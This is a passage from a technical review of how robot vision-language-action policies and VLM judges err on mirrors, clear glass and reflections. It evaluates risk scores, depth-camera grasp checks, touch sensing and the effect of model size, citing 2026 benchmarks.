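The same arithmetic applies to VLMs that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. On *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, they reach a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. If both shares were 77%, a VLM would raise about 257 alarms in the example with 50 failures, and only 15% of them would be for real failures. VLMs may also misread the same scenes as the policy, as their answers to Hong and colleagues' mirror questions suggest.

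How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. At 95 false alarms per 1,000 runs, moving the wrist camera for a second look may be acceptable, but calling a person each time may not be.

### When every estimate agrees on the reflection

Disagreement among sampled actions reveals indecision, so it can miss errors that a policy makes consistently. For example, a cup's reflection might appear 20 centimetres away from the cup. If half of the sampled actions aim at the cup and half at the reflection, their standard deviation is 10 centimetres, which is easy to detect. If the reflection looks so much like a cup that every sample aims at it, the standard deviation is close to zero even though every sample is 20 centimetres off.

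Comparing samples can also miss some uncertainty. If each sample has a 90% chance of aiming at the reflection, five independent samples will all aim at it 59% of the time.

Comparing copies of the model with slightly different weights may not catch a reflection mistaken for a cup either. The copies share the original model's training and receive the same image. They disagree most where the training data contain few examples of what to do, but the data contain many pictures of cups. Every copy may therefore output the same reach toward a convincing reflection.

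None of the risk scores described here has been tested on mirrors, clear glass or shadows alone. The closest test is Huang and colleagues' evaluation of VLAConf on the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, which can include altered shadows. π0.5 succeeded in 96% of those runs, but they suspect that VLAConf assigned high confidence to a few of the failures. They had also refitted the Platt scaling on labelled runs from the altered scenes, and a tester would not have such runs for an unexpected shadow.

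Several signals could still respond to a reflection or a clear glass, though for now these are predictions:

- **Unfamiliarity of the whole scene.** A mirror also shows its frame and a second robot arm, which the demonstrations probably lack. A score like Keller and colleagues' might rise before the arm moves. It might also rise for a harmless mirror or a matte panel. An empty glass may hardly affect it, because most of the image still shows ordinary tabletop.
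- **Disagreement about distance.** When the policy cannot tell how far away a clear glass is, sampled actions or altered models may stop at different distances. If they all place the glass where the background is, they will agree and the score will stay low.
- **Known mirror failures.** SAFE could learn from labelled runs in which a robot reached for reflections. The policy's internal values may contain traces of the mirror's frame even if they do not affect the movement. Someone would first have to collect those failures.
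- **New images after a failed grasp.** When the gripper closes on nothing, the next wrist image shows no cup between the fingers. The policy's internal values may then resemble those from other failed runs. This signal comes after the error but could stop the robot from carrying an empty gripper to the shelf.

### Testing a risk score with a mirror

The matte panels from the mirror test also work as controls for a risk score. The tester should fit the score and set its threshold without any mirror runs, then leave both unchanged. If the score rises equally for the mirror and the panel, the rise is due to an unfamiliar object and not to the reflection.

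Comparing failed and successful runs within one task, all in front of the mirror, tests whether the score predicts failure. Pooling mirror runs with ordinary ones can give a high AUROC just because the mirror runs look unusual and fail more often. A timer that raises an alarm when a run takes longer than usual is a useful baseline.

Evaluators can test the central difficulty directly by using the logged gripper commands to separate failures in which the gripper aimed at the reflection from other failures. If sampled actions disagree less in these failures than in successful runs, that is good evidence that disagreement misses this error. The evaluation should also record whether each alarm came before or after the gripper closed.

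For a score that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)],

where m is the number of failures and n the number of successes. With 20 of each, chance alone can move the AUROC by about 0.18 in either direction. With 100 of each, it is about 0.08.

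## Checking what the policy sees against depth and touch

Every risk score in the previous section comes from the policy's own images or internal values, so a convincing reflection can leave all of them low. A separate sensor, such as a depth camera or force sensors in the fingers, can provide evidence that the policy is wrong.

Developers can give the policy a depth image as another input, and the network then learns from demonstrations how much weight to put on it. Alternatively, separate software can use the depth image to check where the gripper is about to close. This check works best when the policy has not seen the same depth image. If a wrong depth value misleads the policy, the planned grasp will agree with that value and the check will miss the error.

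### Checking a planned grasp

1. Find the planned grasp point. In the policy's next action chunk, find the step that closes the gripper and add up the movements before it to get the position of the fingertips. If the policy outputs joint angles, calculate the position from the arm's geometry.
2. Express that point in the camera's coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance straight ahead. The point appears at pixel u = fX/Z + u₀, v = fY/Z + v₀, where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image.
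3. Take the median depth in a small window around that pixel. If more than half of the window has no value, treat it as a hole.
4. Calculate the mismatch e = D − (Z − r), where D is the measured depth and r is half the object's thickness. The correction r is needed because the fingers close around the middle of an object, while the camera measures its front.
5. If e is within the tolerance, let the arm continue. If it is larger, or the window is a hole, move the camera and repeat the check. After a second failure, stop or call a person.

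The check has to run before the arm blocks the camera's view of the object. A wrist camera has a clearer view but stops working close up. Rasool and colleagues give a minimum distance of about 7 centimetres for theirs. The system in *DiNBV-Grasp* (2026), which chooses viewpoints for grasping, keeps the camera at least 15 centimetres away. The length of the action chunk also limits the warning time. If a policy outputs 16 steps at 20 steps a second, the step that closes the gripper appears at most 0.8 seconds before it runs.

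Suppose a camera with f = 600 and its image centre at (320, 240) looks level across a table. The policy plans to grasp a mug 8 centimetres wide at X = 20, Y = 5 and Z = 60 centimetres. The planned point appears at pixel (520, 290), and the front of the mug should be about 56 centimetres away. If the camera measures 56.3 centimetres, the mismatch is 0.3 centimetres.

The tolerance has to allow for sensor noise σₛ, errors in the camera's known position σ_c, and uncertainty about the object's thickness σᵣ:

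τ = 3√(σₛ² + σ_c² + σᵣ²).

Rasool and colleagues fitted the noise of their wrist camera with σₛ = 0.35 × (d/20)^1.79 millimetres, where d is the distance in centimetres. At 60 centimetres this gives 2.5 millimetres. If the other two errors are 5 millimetres each, τ is 2.25 centimetres. A noiseless sensor would reduce it only to 2.1 centimetres, so careful camera calibration matters more than sensor precision. A tester can also set the tolerance from data by recording e in 50 successful grasps and applying the conformal rule from the previous section.

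The table applies the check to five cases. In the first four, a wall stands 100 centimetres from the camera. In the last, a mirror stands 80 centimetres from the camera, so the mug's image is at 100 centimetres.

| Case | Planned Z | Expected depth | Measured depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, correct plan | 60 cm | 56 cm | 56.3 cm | Continue |
| Mug, plan 4 cm short | 56 cm | 52 cm | 56.3 cm | Look again |
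| Clear glass, correct plan, camera measures the wall | 60 cm | 56 cm | 100 cm | Look again |
| Clear glass, correct plan, depth hole | 60 cm | 56 cm | None | Look again |
| Reach for the mug's reflection | 100 cm | 96 cm | 96.3 cm | Continue |

The check detects the 4-centimetre error but would miss one of 1.5 centimetres. It often detects sideways errors too, because the line of sight then misses the object and hits the background. It can't show whether the robot is reaching for the right mug.

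### Systems that make similar checks

Several robot systems compare movements with the geometry of the scene, though none of those below follows the five steps above exactly. In *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*, Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe POT-VLA, which runs on a humanoid robot with a depth camera in its head. A network outlines each relevant object in the colour image. Software converts the valid depth pixels inside the outline into 3D points, discards points outside the known workspace, and records the object's position and size. The VLA, GR00T N1.7, receives these records as extra input.

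After each action chunk, POT-VLA measures the objects again and tests conditions such as whether the cup is inside the basket. If an object is hidden or its position is uncertain, the robot looks again before it moves on. Across eight kinds of task, successes rose from 39 to 71 out of 80 trials, but this gain combines the effect of the extra input with that of the checks.

Ren and colleagues use the same records to guide the movement and to verify it. They argue that separate records can come to disagree, so that the robot moves to the next step too early or handles the wrong object. But an error in a shared record affects both the policy and the check. If a cup's reflection lies inside the workspace limits, POT-VLA could record it as the target and then measure the gripper's progress towards it.

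*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks the grasp when the gripper closes, or shortly before. It builds point clouds of the gripper, the object and its destination, and measures how well they line up. Depending on the result, the robot continues, adjusts its position or repeats the step. The tolerances come from recorded runs. On four real-world two-armed tasks with 100 trials each, success rose by an average of 15.9 points, but the policies had also been trained to recover from failures.

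A separate benchmark isolates the effect of checking and planning in stages, because the versions of each policy with and without the checks trained on the same recovery data. Each run starts just after a failure. π0 recovered from 57.2% of simple failures with the checks and 38.8% without them. For failures that needed several corrections, the rates were 21.2% and 15.8%. The average gain across three policies was 7.5 percentage points.

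CARE estimates distances from colour images with a network called Depth Anything 3. These estimates can show that a gripper has closed beside a block, but they are weak protection against errors caused by reflections. The verifier in *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) has the same limit. It is a separately trained network that estimates the distance to the target from the wrist image, the instruction and the robot's state.

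Agentic policies can run these checks themselves. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), general models that could query noisy depth measurements needed fewer planning decisions. Removing an explicit self-check based on camera projection increased both the number of decisions and the time needed. *CAPEX* (2026) instructs its model to locate a target from two outside cameras and to act only if the results agree within a few centimetres. According to the instructions, a pixel that misses the target lands on whatever is behind it, which makes the point appear much too far away.

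### Glass usually triggers the check

*Beyond RGB-D*, Ameen and Baskaran's survey of how robots perceive glass and mirrors, confirms that clear objects often leave a hole in the depth image or return the distance of the background. Either result triggers the check, even when the policy has located the glass correctly, so an alarm on glass means only that the depth camera can't confirm the plan. A robot that stopped at every such alarm would often fail to pick up glasses it had located correctly.

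The check can also miss an error. Suppose a box stands just behind the glass, with its front 66 centimetres from the camera. A policy that places the centre of the glass at 70 centimetres, 10 centimetres too far away, puts the front of the glass at 66. The camera measures the box through the glass and also gives 66, so the check passes. This is most likely when the policy took its distance from the same depth image.

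Some transparent objects also produce errors too small to trigger an alarm reliably. *MAROON* (Wirth, Bräunig et al., 2024) measured 45 objects with three optical depth cameras and an imaging radar. For a transparent flowerpot 30 centimetres away, the average depth error was 5.2 centimetres for the time-of-flight camera, 3.5 for an ordinary stereo camera and 2.1 for a stereo camera that projects its own infrared pattern. The last error is close to the tolerance in the example, so the check would fire at some pixels and not others.

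Ameen and Baskaran point out that one depth value per pixel may not be enough for see-through scenes, where the line of sight passes through several surfaces. They describe methods that estimate the distance to both the glass and the background. These estimates could help a robot choose its next view, but they are inferred from images and cannot replace a measurement.

### Why a reflection can pass the check

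A depth camera should measure a reflected cup as if it stood behind the mirror. Wirth and colleagues' data partly confirm this. They placed a mirror 30 centimetres from their sensors and compared the measured depth with the mirror's true surface.

| Sensor | Average error, whole mirror | Average error, edges left out |
|---|---|---|
| Time-of-flight camera | 37.8 cm | 39.7 cm |
| Stereo camera with projected pattern | 39.7 cm | 43.8 cm |
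| Ordinary stereo camera | 30.8 cm | 36.0 cm |
| Imaging radar | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm |

Wirth and colleagues explain that the time-of-flight camera measures the first surface that scatters light after the mirror reflects it. The size of these errors shows that the optical cameras did not measure the glass, but not whether they measured the reflected objects accurately.

Nguyen, Meunier and Huynh (2019), in *Matching-based Depth Camera and Mirrors for 3D Reconstruction*, placed two mirrors around a sphere and recorded the scene with a Kinect, a depth camera that projects a pattern of infrared dots. They reflected the points that appeared behind each mirror back through its plane and combined them with the points the camera measured directly. The combined points fitted a sphere with an error of less than 1 centimetre, and the estimated radius was 117 millimetres, compared with a true radius of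 115. If the mirrors had seriously distorted the depth, the three sets of points would not have fitted one sphere so well.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that a projected pattern can still work in a mirror because the mirror reflects the light twice, once on the way to the object and once on the way back. The second reflection undoes the reversal caused by the first. They expected time-of-flight cameras to be less reliable, because the light's path is harder to predict. But *Assessment of gait normality using a depth camera and mirrors* (2019) used a time-of-flight camera with two mirrors to record people on a treadmill, and found most of the reflected points usable after excluding some ambiguous pixels.

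The error is below 1 centimetre and the tolerance is 2.25 centimetres, so a reach for the reflection would pass the check. CAPEX's rule that two camera views must agree would also accept the reflection. These predictions are well supported, but none of these studies put a grasping robot in front of the mirror. Mirrors that are curved, dirty or seen at a steep angle may behave differently.

The radar result suggests that radar could serve as an independent sensor. The radio waves passed through the glass and bounced off the metal coating behind it, so the radar measured the mirror as a solid surface. But its average error was 7.4 centimetres for a candle and 3.6 centimetres for a soft toy, and it missed more of the objects' surfaces than the cameras did. Radar could be used to confirm that nothing solid blocks the way to a planned point, but it is a poor replacement for a depth camera.

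### Do models notice that the depth is wrong?

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues tested whether VLMs can account for misleading depth in mirror scenes. Their benchmark, MIRA-Bench, contains 1,011 colour images with depth maps from 525 real scenes. The reflective surfaces include flat and curved mirrors, glass, water and screens. Its 14,140 questions cover, for example, whether an object is visible directly or only as a reflection, where a reflected object really is, and whether moving in a given direction risks a collision.

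The best of ten models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.1% for random guessing, even though the images marked the outlines of the reflective surfaces. People scored 85.0% with colour images alone and 90.7% when they also had depth maps, so the depth maps contained useful information.

Yin and colleagues then varied the input to one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

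| Input | All questions | Can the camera reach the object? | Is there a collision risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 30.3% | 57.2% | 52.6% |
| Colour and depth | 29.6% | 61.4% | 36.0% |
| Colour and mirror outline | 31.3% | 62.1% | 45.7% |
| Colour, depth and mirror outline | 30.4% | 56.0% | 38.3% |

Depth hardly changed the overall score but reduced accuracy on collision questions by 16.6 points. The percentages reported for these questions are all consistent with a total of 175, which would mean that correct answers fell from 92 to 63. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, even after accounting for its being the largest change among eight question types. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model treated the distances in the mirror as real and the reflected space as free space.

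A control with 10,000 questions about scenes without mirrors supports this explanation. Adding depth changed the accuracy of four models by less than one point, so an extra image does not generally lower their accuracy. However, the control questions were about spatial relations, not collisions. Testing the collision questions in ordinary rooms would show whether the mirrors caused the drop. The evidence for the drop also comes from a single model with 9 billion parameters. SpatialRGPT, a model designed to use depth, gained 1.8 points from depth on a subset of the mirror questions, but still scored only 39.3%.

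If a robot should stop a movement because of a measured distance, a fixed rule should compare the numbers. Adding a depth image to the model's input does not check what the model perceives.

### Workspace limits and mirror detection

The simplest protection against phantom targeting is a limit on where the gripper may go. In the example with the mug, the mirror stands 80 centimetres from the camera and the policy aims for a point at 100. If the workspace limit is set at 80, the software can reject the command without a depth image. On a mirrored table, a limit 1 centimetre below the tabletop would block any reach for the reflection of a point more than 1 centimetre above it.

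Workspace limits don't stop a robot from hitting a mirror left in the middle of the workspace, and collision filters may not either. *WBAG* (2026) describes filters that adjust a VLA's movements to keep the robot clear of obstacles, and extends them from the gripper to the whole arm and the object it holds. But a filter needs the obstacles' locations, and if these come from a map made with an optical depth camera, a mirror can appear in it as open space.

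If a mirror stays in place, a tester can measure its plane once. Nguyen and colleagues stuck markers on each mirror and fitted a plane to the markers' measured positions, because the frame was too thin to use. The software can then treat any point seen through the mirror and lying behind its plane as a reflection, and can reflect that point back across the plane to find the real object.

A robot needs a detector to find mirrors it doesn't already know about. Yin and colleagues list several networks that outline mirrors in images. MirrorNet, from 2019, uses the contrast between the mirror's contents and its surroundings. PDNet adds depth, and MirrorSAM2 works on video. Marking the mirror did little to improve Qwen3.5-9B's overall score, but a depth check can use the outline without having to interpret reflections, by treating every depth value inside it as missing. The robot then looks again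 or stops. A detector that depends on the mirror's frame may still miss a mirrored tabletop that fills most of the view.

### Depth as an input to the policy

Rasool and colleagues investigated why studies disagree about whether depth cameras help learned policies. In a simulator, they separately added two faults of real sensors, noise and holes, to perfect depth images, in amounts matched to their measurements of a wrist camera. A small policy called ACT, with one of three image encoders, controlled a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. They trained every version eight times and tested each trained policy in 200 episodes.

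Adding depth with the camera's usual noise but no holes raised success by about 10 points over colour images alone for all three encoders. At twenty times the noise, depth still added between 5.6 and 11.0 points. When holes covered 16.1% of the wrist image, depth changed success by between −1.3 and +1.8 points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. On a second task, stacking cubes, holes reduced the gain from 19.3 to 6.4 points.

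Part of the gain may come from the larger network rather than the depth measurements. When Rasool and colleagues gave the policy a constant depth value, which contains no information about the scene, success at stacking still rose by 9.1 points. The comparison between depth with and without holes is the stronger result because both versions use the same network.

The policies received a validity mask along with each depth image. To find out whether the missing values or the mask caused the problem, Rasool and colleagues filled the holes with the nearest valid depth, marked every pixel in the mask as valid, or did both. They measured reliance on depth as the drop in success when a blank depth map replaced the real one. The ranges cover the three encoders on the cube-picking task.

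| Depth image | Gain over colour alone, in points | Reliance on depth, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No holes | 9.9 to 10.0 | 34.9 to 51.8 |
| Holes empty, marked missing | −1.3 to 1.8 | 2.7 to 17.9 |
| Holes filled, marked missing | No clear gain | 4.4 to 23.2 |
| Holes empty, marked valid | No clear gain | 16.0 to 56.6 |
| Holes filled, marked valid | 7.1 to 10.6 | Close to no holes |

The third row is surprising because filling the holes did not help as long as the mask still marked them. The mask itself seems to make the policy learn to ignore depth and rely on colour, because it marks part of the input as missing in every training image. In the fourth row, the policy did use depth, but the empty pixels gave a distance of zero for a sixth of the view. Rasool and colleagues did not look inside the networks, so their explanation remains a hypothesis, although it fits all five rows.

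Blanking the depth overstates how much a policy uses it, because a blank map is also unfamiliar to the policy. A fairer test substitutes the depth image from another scene. In this test, the policies trained without holes lost between 8.1 and 33.2 points, while those trained with holes lost at most 2.4. A tester can run it on any policy with a depth input to find out whether the policy uses depth at all.

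Holes that appear only after training do more harm. When policies trained on complete depth images were given images with holes over 2% of their area, success fell by 10.9 to 28.4 points. At the real camera's rate of holes, all three did worse than policies that had never used depth, by 4.1, 14.2 and 27.1 points, though the 4.1-point difference could be due to chance. A robot trained on a simulator's perfect depth could therefore perform worse with a real depth camera than one that doesn't use depth at all.

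All these tests ran in simulation, and none used a VLA. Rasool and colleagues predict that a VLA with the same kind of depth input would also learn to ignore it. Most of the holes they tested were small squares in random places, whereas real holes form larger patches that stay on the same surfaces. A hole that covers exactly the glass the robot has to grasp could have a different effect.

### VLAs that learn depth or receive 3D points

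Some VLAs avoid holes by not using a depth camera. Rasool and colleagues list DepthVLA and QDepth-VLA, both from 2025, among the models that learn to predict depth from colour images or use depth only during training. Chen, Pacaud and Schmid (2026) mention related designs in *Hi3R-VLA*. SpatialVLA adds the output of a pretrained depth estimator to the image features, and SpatialForcing trains the policy's internal features to resemble those of a 3D reconstruction network.

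Such training can improve a policy's distance estimates in ordinary scenes, but a separate depth camera is still a useful check. If the training depth data came from an optical sensor, it may contain the false distances that mirrors produce.

Hi3R-VLA itself uses measured depth. It combines the images from several depth cameras into a point cloud and represents the planned gripper positions in the same coordinates, so the network can compare the two directly. To attach colour features to the points, it projects each point into the images and keeps only matches with a consistent depth. The grasp check does much the same thing for a different purpose. The shared coordinates make the planned positions easy to read out, but because the policy depends on the same depth measurements, an independent check would need another sensor.

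### Depth for GPT-6 Astra

Zhou and colleagues compared five kinds of input for GPT-6 Astra on four simulated tasks, with 40 trials for each input.

| Input | Success rate | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 47.5% | 34.6 |
| Plus camera parameters | 60.0% | 26.3 |
| Plus camera parameters, with a depth estimate required before acting | 62.5% | 28.9 |
| Colour images and a tool that returns the 3D position of a chosen pixel | 60.0% | 27.0 |
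| Colour images and true depth map | 67.5% | 24.2 |

If depth made no difference, the rise from 47.5% to 67.5% would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that depth helps is only moderate. The drop in the number of actions also suggests that it helps. Where a depth camera returns the right surface, it is roughly ten times as precise as the model's own estimates, which were off by 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres on average.

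The pixel tool gave exact positions but did no better than the camera parameters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model still had to choose useful pixels and work out how the points related to the space around them, whereas a depth map shows all the surfaces at once. Such a tool also returns an accurate position when the model chooses the wrong pixel. The grasp check avoids that problem because it calculates the pixel from the planned movement.

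### Filling holes for the policy and keeping them for the check

Rasool and colleagues recommend filling holes in the depth image and marking them as valid before the policy receives it. The grasp check needs the holes left unfilled, because a hole at the planned grasp point is a warning. If a clear tumbler leaves a hole and the software fills it with the nearest valid depth, the image may show a smooth stretch of table or wall where the tumbler stands. Rasool and colleagues also warn that filling can put invented depth on the object the robot has to grasp.

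The solution is to keep two copies of the depth image. The policy gets the filled image, prepared the same way as in training, and the check gets the raw image with the original mask. The log should contain both so that an investigator can tell whether the policy acted on a measured distance or a filled one.

Holes will also cause false alarms. If a sixth of the wrist camera's depth image is missing, a check that reads a single pixel could fire on about one grasp in six, even with ordinary objects. Reading a window of pixels helps with scattered holes but less with large patches. Moving the camera a few centimetres often works better, since some holes appear only where one of the two lenses has no view of the surface. DiNBV-Grasp ends the attempt and returns the arm to a safe position if its first round of viewpoints produces no valid observation.

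### Touch

Touch works on mirrors and glass because it does not depend on light. If a gripper reaches for a cup's reflection that appears 100 centimetres away and meets resistance at 80, it has hit a solid surface that the cameras did not show. The robot should then stop and treat that surface as an obstacle. It should approach a fragile glass slowly enough that the first contact does no damage.

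Touch can also reveal an empty grasp. The simplest sign is a gripper that closes completely, but this fails with thin objects, and the fingers can also stop against something other than the target. *AGM* (2026), which adds a memory of completed steps to an unmodified VLA, counts a grasp only if the gripper has risen 3 centimetres and the sensors still register a load. A second test tracks points around the grasp in the camera image and requires them to move by more than 8 pixels; a 3-centimetre lift moves them about 16. An empty gripper fails the test and the robot doesn't go on to the placing step, so this check would have stopped the robot that carried nothing to the shelf.

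Touch can also help a policy do the task. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra different combinations of camera images and touch readings on five simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle on a shelf. They ran 100 trials for each combination.

| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Colour images | 14% |
| Touch only | 16% |
| Colour and touch, as an image from the sensor | 30% |
| Colour and touch, as forces written in text | 50% |
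| Colour and touch, as both image and text | 48% |

The gain from 14% to 50% is far too large to be due to chance. The format accounted for much of it, probably because pictures from a touch sensor look nothing like the photographs the model trained on. In one run, a sharp rise in force led the model to back off and correct the bottle's position before trying again. The tasks come from a benchmark designed for touch sensors, so the gain on ordinary pick-and-place tasks may be smaller. Zhou and colleagues did not count how many of the prevented failures were perceptual grounding errors.

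As in the tests with glass vessels, touch detected the problem late in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), where researchers suddenly moved the target while a robot was working. Comparing camera images typically revealed the change after 0.34 seconds, while gripper readings took 2.39 seconds. When the target moved by only 2 centimetres, the system succeeded in 19 of 45 trials, fewer than it did without verification. A tester should therefore also run each check on ordinary scenes and count the tasks that fail because of it.

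## Whether a larger pretrained model makes fewer errors or more confident ones

A larger model could do both. Suppose a small policy reaches for a cup's reflection in 20 of 100 trials, each time with a confidence of 0.5. A large policy does so in only 5 trials, but with a confidence of 0.95. If software stops the robot whenever confidence falls below 0.7, it prevents all of the small policy's errors and none of the large policy's. A tester therefore needs to know the product

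undetected errors = errors × share of errors that raise no alarm,

which is 20 × 0 = 0 for the small policy and 5 × 1 = 5 for the large one.

The effect of size is hard to isolate. Developers of the leading models generally do not publish parameter counts, and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in training data and how long it reasons. Large general models also tend to run as agentic policies, which receive fresh images more often than most VLAs. Any of these differences could explain a better score.

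### GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy

GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.9%. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that both models ran 2,100 episodes with the same cameras, motion tool and software for turning targets into joint movements. The difference must therefore come from the models, though not necessarily from their size.

The next table compares GPT-6 Astra with DM0.5, the best specialised policy, on the benchmark's five groups of tasks.

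| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization to new scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

GPT-6 Astra leads when the robot has to interpret an unusual request or scene. It arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of episodes, while no specialised policy exceeded 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59.3% of episodes. The general models, unlike the specialised policies, received a written description of each task and its scoring.

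Zhou and colleagues built a harder test of movement, LIBERO-GeoMotion. Its 36 scenes have simple instructions but tight geometry, such as steering a long bar through a narrow opening or standing a book upright in a slot. GPT-6 Astra completed 4 scenes (11.1%) without demonstrations in its input and 18 with them. On a real two-armed robot, it completed 10 of 25 trials without a demonstration and 20 of 25 with one.

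In one real-world task, the robot had to pick up a mango that was longer than the gripper could open, so only a grasp across the short side would work. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 Astra failed all five trials, sometimes because it tried an impossible grasp, which fits the definition of a false affordance. Zhou and colleagues attribute this error to poor planning of the rotation, but underestimating the mango's length could also cause it.

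The improvement with demonstrations suggests that locating objects was often not the main difficulty. A recorded movement from a similar task can show how to turn the wrist, but it usually contains little information about where the mango is now. But on RoboDojo, demonstrations made of images and gripper positions lowered GPT-6 Astra's success from 22.9% to 17.9%, and text demonstrations lowered it to 12.9%. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* suggests that the model may have reused positions from the example in a scene with a different layout. It also cautions that the observed failures do not show whether the cause was perception, physical knowledge or the limits of the motion tool.

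### Evidence closer to perception

Empty grasps are a more direct sign of where a policy perceives an object to be. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general models control of the same real two-armed robot. Every model had the same cameras, the same motion tool and a limit of 40 actions per trial, so the type of policy was constant.

| Model | Gripper closings that caught nothing |
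|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% to 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |

Leet and colleagues found that the two weakest models frequently put the gripper in the wrong place. This supports the view that stronger models make fewer grounding errors, but it doesn't show that size is the cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, missed about as rarely as GPT-6 Astra. A model with a low miss rate can also be slow to correct its position. Claude Opus 5 seldom closed the gripper on nothing, but it took an average of 6.7 actions to position the gripper and often overestimated the target's width.

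In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated perception from action in a set of 1,000 cases called the Embodied Agent Arena. In one test of affordances, the model outlines the part of an object to act on. The score is the overlap between the outline and the correct region, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Spatial questions | Overlap with the correct region | Planning tasks | Manipulation tasks |
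|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 0.44 | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 0.38 | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 0.31 | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 0.40 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 0.29 | 48.4% | 18.7% |

The models' ranking changes from column to column. Qwen-Max answered spatial questions about as well as GPT-6 Astra but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks, so a good score on questions about pictures is weak evidence that a robot will act correctly. In some cases, a model marked a region that overlapped the correct part of the object but chose a contact point that missed it.

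Errors of the same average size can also have different causes. One model may estimate every distance as 20% too long, while another may distort the shape of the scene. Huang and colleagues found that both problems produced similar depth errors. The scaling error is easier to correct, because a single measured distance gives the correction factor for all the others.

On some visual judgments, the best models score higher than people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. *FlowBench* states that its evaluation cannot show whether scale, data or something else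 is responsible for the results.

The advantage varies by visual ability, though. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities in *HumanSightBench* (2026) but trailed Qwen3.8-Max on colour perception. Tracing an object's contour, which a robot must do to make out a clear glass, was among the hardest abilities. The average score was 39.5%, even though one correct answer in three attempts was enough for credit.

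### Comparing sizes within one model family

Comparing two models from the same developer and generation is fairer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in sets of four variants, and the main score is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each. On the 51 sets in the vision category, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.9%. Luna is among the smallest and fastest models tested, so this is good evidence in favour of larger models. But higher-tier models don't always score higher. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 77.3%, compared with 69.9% for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon.

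The sizes of open models are known, so their results can be compared by size. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 125 kinds of spatial puzzle, such as moving a sofa around a corner, which the models had to solve by clicking and dragging on a web page. The table compares these results with those from the Embodied Agent Arena and from MirrorBench, the test in which a model steers a simulated hand to a mark it can see in a mirror.

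| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| TuringSpace, puzzles solved | Qwen3.8-27B: 5.9% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.7% |
| Embodied Agent Arena, spatial questions | Qwen-27B: 48.0% | Qwen-397B: 50.6% |
| Embodied Agent Arena, manipulation tasks | Qwen-27B: 11.0% | Qwen-397B: 9.9% |
| MirrorBench, overall score | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: −0.05 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 0.01 |

The large gain on TuringSpace came with a roughly ninetyfold increase in size, from 27 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters. The other comparisons showed little or no gain. In manipulation, the smaller Qwen model completed 20 of 182 tasks and the larger one 18. On the mirror test, neither model completed any trials, and Guo and colleagues measured a higher score, 0.08, for InternVL3.5-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, since models with similar names can also differ in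 training data and design. ShadowBench showed a similar split between reading visible shadows and inferring missing ones.

### When training outweighs size

Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 solved examples of their puzzles. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, about the same as the 32.0% of Kimi K3, a model with about 300 times as many parameters. The training examples covered the same kinds of puzzle as the test, which gave the small model an advantage. But it also improved on photographs of robot workspaces, which were absent from the training data. Its score rose from 38.3% to 58.1% on a test of pointing to objects and free space from a description, and from 67.6% to 79.8% on a test of finding the part of an object that allows an action.

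The vision encoder, which turns pixels into features, stayed fixed throughout this training, so it must already have supplied much of the information needed for the better answers. The rest of the model learned to use that information. This suggests that some grounding errors in small VLAs can be fixed without a larger network.

Training had a similar effect on accuracy in mirror scenes. Yin and colleagues tested three Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 22.8% with the oldest to 30.4% with the newest, close to GPT-5.4's 32.3%. The newest Qwen model slightly outscored GPT-5.4, 32.5% to 30.5%, at telling whether an object was visible directly, in a reflection or both.

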